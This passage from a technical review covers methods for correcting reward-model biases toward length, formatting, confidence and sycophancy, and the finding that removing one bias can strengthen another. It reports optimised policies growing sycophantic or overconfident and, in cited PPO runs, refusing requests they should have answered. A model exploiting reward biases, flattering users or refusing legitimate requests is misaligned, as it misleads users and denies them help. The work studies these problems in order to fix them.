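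Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, so many batches had none, which made the correlation unstable. Penalizing bold text alone lowered accuracy on the chat part of the RewardBench benchmark from 98.3% to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the penalty for batches without it, which brought accuracy back to 98.0%.

The table compares a reward model with no correction, one with two heads and grouped pairs, and one trained after deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data. The accuracy figures exclude test pairs in which only one answer had either format.

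| Method | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Both corrections nearly removed the preference in paired tests, but only the two-head model kept its accuracy. The researchers used their corrected model to rank existing language models, not to optimize one, so there is no evidence yet that it helps under any optimizer. A preference close to 50% does not guarantee a good outcome, because their reward model without planted pairs was also nearly neutral about lists, and using it still led to more of them.

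### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Their method, null-space projection, starts from pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as a padded and a concise correct answer to the same math question. Let $h$ be the reward model's internal representation of an answer just before the layer that outputs the score. The average difference between the padded and the concise representations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. The method then removes that direction from every answer's representation:

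$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. If the output layer computes $r = w^\top h$ plus a constant, the edit subtracts $\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$ from the score. It therefore counteracts a bias either for or against padding, which is useful because newer reward models are often biased against it.

Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

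Removing too much from a reward model can discard useful information. Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward models preferred high-confidence labels on answers to questions they could answer correctly. Removing the full confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

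The method failed to correct sycophancy. It could not lower a reward model's scores for responses that agree with users' mistakes without also lowering its scores for responses that agree with users who were right, or causing other harm. Apparently, no single direction separates the two kinds of agreement well enough.

Fein and colleagues tested the length edit with best-of-64 sampling from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On chat prompts, answers chosen by the edited reward models beat those chosen by the unedited ones in 51.5% to 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, from the Allen Institute, they won only 46.2%. On math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the DeBERTa reward model. The benefit is modest and was shown only for best-of-64 sampling, because the researchers did not train policies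 against the edited models. They also had to compute a new length direction for the chat prompts, because the quality of the edit depends on the texts used to build it.

### Correcting the wrong correlation

Lamparth and colleagues compared null-space projection with a calibration method from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length across all prompts and subtracts the curve. On chat prompts, calibration lowered the average strength of the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly with calibration, from 0.10 to 0.12, while null-space projection lowered it to 0.04.

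Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation between length and reward within a prompt affects what they select. This can differ greatly from the correlation across prompts. Suppose answers to essay requests are long and score high, while answers to requests for a date are short and score low. Length and reward will then correlate across prompts even if an essay's length doesn't affect its score. Subtracting the overall trend from the reward would penalize longer essays.

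Something similar seems to have happened on the chat prompts. Three of the five reward models had slightly favored longer answers to the same prompt and favored shorter ones after the calibration. With two reward models, the answers selected after calibration lost more often than they won against those selected without it. On math problems, accuracy with the Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

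### Editing only the output layer

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the weights $w$ of the output layer. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Each of several named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, gets its own coordinate $z_a$. Natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites teach the network what each coordinate should represent. The method then computes how the internal representation varies with the attribute, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$, and edits the output layer:

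$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

The covariance between the reward and the coordinate is $w^\top C_a$ before the edit and $(1-\lambda)\,w^\top C_a$ after it, so it is zero at $\lambda = 1$. By the covariance rule, weak optimization spreads a feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward, so zero covariance is close to the right target. However, the edit uses answers from a preference dataset, and the covariance may differ among the policy's own answers to a single prompt.

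For each attribute, the researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons too much. Given a new set of unlabeled answers, BiasReducer chooses which attributes to correct by ranking them on how strongly each varies with the reward and how much its edit changes the scores. Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on one bias benchmark and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. On pairs where style points to the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still about what guessing would give.

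Liu and colleagues trained policies against an edited reward model. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B's answers grew by 4%, compared with 21% under the original reward model. Its verbosity score rose to 0.58 rather than 0.74, and its quality score was higher (4.53 against 4.29). Llama-3.2-3B's sycophancy score fell from 0.06 to 0.03 with the edited reward model but nearly doubled with the original, at about the same quality.

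The researchers also applied best-of-n to the same two policies, with $n$ = 16, 64 and 256, and reported less verbosity and sycophancy at comparable quality. BiasReducer therefore helped under two optimizers, which makes it the best-supported of these corrections for a named bias. But both tests used a single reward model and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and did not measure confidence or factual accuracy.

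### A penalty matched to the optimizer

Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty starts from the outcome the developer wants. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, it aims for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that optimization would otherwise produce. The covariance rule shows how large the penalty must be. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without agreement. Subtracting $c$ points from every agreeing answer multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-c/\beta}$. The odds therefore stay the same if

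$$c = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, agreement is already becoming rarer and no penalty is necessary.

In the emoji example, this gives $c = 1$ at every $\beta$, which exactly cancels the one-point bonus. In general, the penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimizes. In the earlier case, 10% of answers have a feature and score 1, while 1% of the others score 5 and the rest score 0. The penalty is 0.79 points at $\beta = 2$ but zero at $\beta = 0.5$, because optimization then favors the rare five-point answers so strongly that the feature becomes less common even without a penalty.

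The guarantee applies to the KL-regularized optimum and does not extend to best-of-n. In the earlier example where nine in ten agreeing answers outscored a correction, weak KL-regularized optimization would need no penalty, but best-of-2 would still increase agreement. Applying the penalty also requires a way to recognize agreement with a mistake. A penalty on all agreement would also make the policy less likely to confirm what a user gets right.

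### Reward bias substitution

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they asked the policy factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct.

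| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (calibration error) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

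The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the stronger setting, the policy also became more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence predicted less well which answers were right. These changes did not occur without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Removing a reward for length could raise confidence. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the base policy's answers and have a correlation of -0.5, because hedging takes extra words. The reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of either, and $\beta = 1$. At the KL-regularized optimum, average length and confidence are each half a standard deviation above the base policy's averages. If the developer removes the reward for length, average length falls to half a standard deviation below the base policy's average, but average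 confidence rises to a full standard deviation above it, because the reward no longer favors longer answers, which tend to be more hedged.

This fits the earlier finding that the same Skywork model often scores a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. But Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change during training. That preference also doesn't explain the lower accuracy, since sounding more certain does not make an answer wrong. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

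The experiment used one optimizer, one policy and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues also cite PPO experiments with a similar length penalty, in which the win rate still declined late in training and the policies began refusing requests they should have answered. These experiments suggest that the side effects of a length penalty vary with the policy and the reward model, but they are weaker evidence because they did not include a comparison with the refusals of an unpenalized policy.

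Standard tests of a reward model would miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They prove this by constructing four base policies for which the same correction gives identical test results but different outcomes after optimization. The covariance rule is consistent with this result because it also depends on the base policy.

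Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward-model biases and found that none measured enough to rule out one bias replacing another. Twelve showed that the optimized policy improved but did not report what happened to the biases they had not targeted. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run on at least two different base policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers.
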